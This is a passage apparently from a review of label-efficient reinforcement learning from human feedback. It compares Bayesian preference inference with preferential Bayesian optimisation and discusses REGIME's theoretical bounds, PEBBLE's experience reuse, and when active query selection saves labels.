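*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (Cercola, Capretti and Formentin, 2025) tests only the choice of questions, in problems with no transitions to learn. Its method trains a neural reward model on the answers and estimates a distribution over the weights of the last layer. It draws one reward function from this distribution and picks the option that function rates highest. To choose the second option, it mixes two criteria, favoring strong candidates and those whose chance of beating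 the first option is most uncertain.

They compared the new method with preferential Bayesian optimisation, an established method that models the unknown reward with a Gaussian process. A Gaussian process is a statistical model whose computation grows with the cube of the number of answers. The task was to find the minimum of a test function from pairwise comparisons. With two variables and five runs, the new method ended with 44% lower error. With ten variables, the older method ran out of memory after 650 questions, while the new one completed its 4,000.

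Some of this advantage comes from computing speed. With two variables, the older method asked only about 850 questions within the ten-hour limit, so the final errors are based on different numbers of answers. A separate test varied only the mixture of strong and uncertain rivals, over 38 runs with two variables. Equal weighting needed the fewest questions, fewer than using only one kind of rival. That supports adapting questions to earlier answers, since the agent can't identify strong rivals until people have answered some questions.

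### REGIME and the sources of the savings

None of these experiments uses REGIME, and Yang and colleagues cite it only as theoretical work. The closest test is the Cartpole experiment, where LRPO-OD applies REGIME's greedy rule to recorded trajectories, but the experiment doesn't isolate the rule's effect.

The experiments with error-free scripts couldn't confirm REGIME's count of answers, because the factor 1/ε² arises from people's noisy answers when two trajectories are almost equally good. A script that always prefers the higher total reward settles such a pair with one answer. Driss and colleagues restore some of this difficulty by having the script answer close calls randomly, but it still makes no errors once the difference exceeds the threshold, whereas under the Bradley–Terry–Luce model the error rate falls gradually.

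The most consistent evidence of label savings is for reusing experience, though it comes mainly from PEBBLE, where reuse helped before any exploration phase was added. The savings are indirect, because an agent that learns faster from its experience needs less supervision. The reward-free phase helped in PEBBLE and, on two of three tasks, in the older method. However, it lasts only about 1% of the steps, so it is far shorter than the exploration that REGIME requires.

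How much it helps to choose questions seems to depend on how many answers are available. With up to 1,400 answers, Lee and colleagues found that random questions worked as well as chosen ones on two of three tasks, and Christiano and colleagues found that choosing by disagreement sometimes made results worse. With ten answers, OPRIDE's rule raised the average score from 58 to 83.
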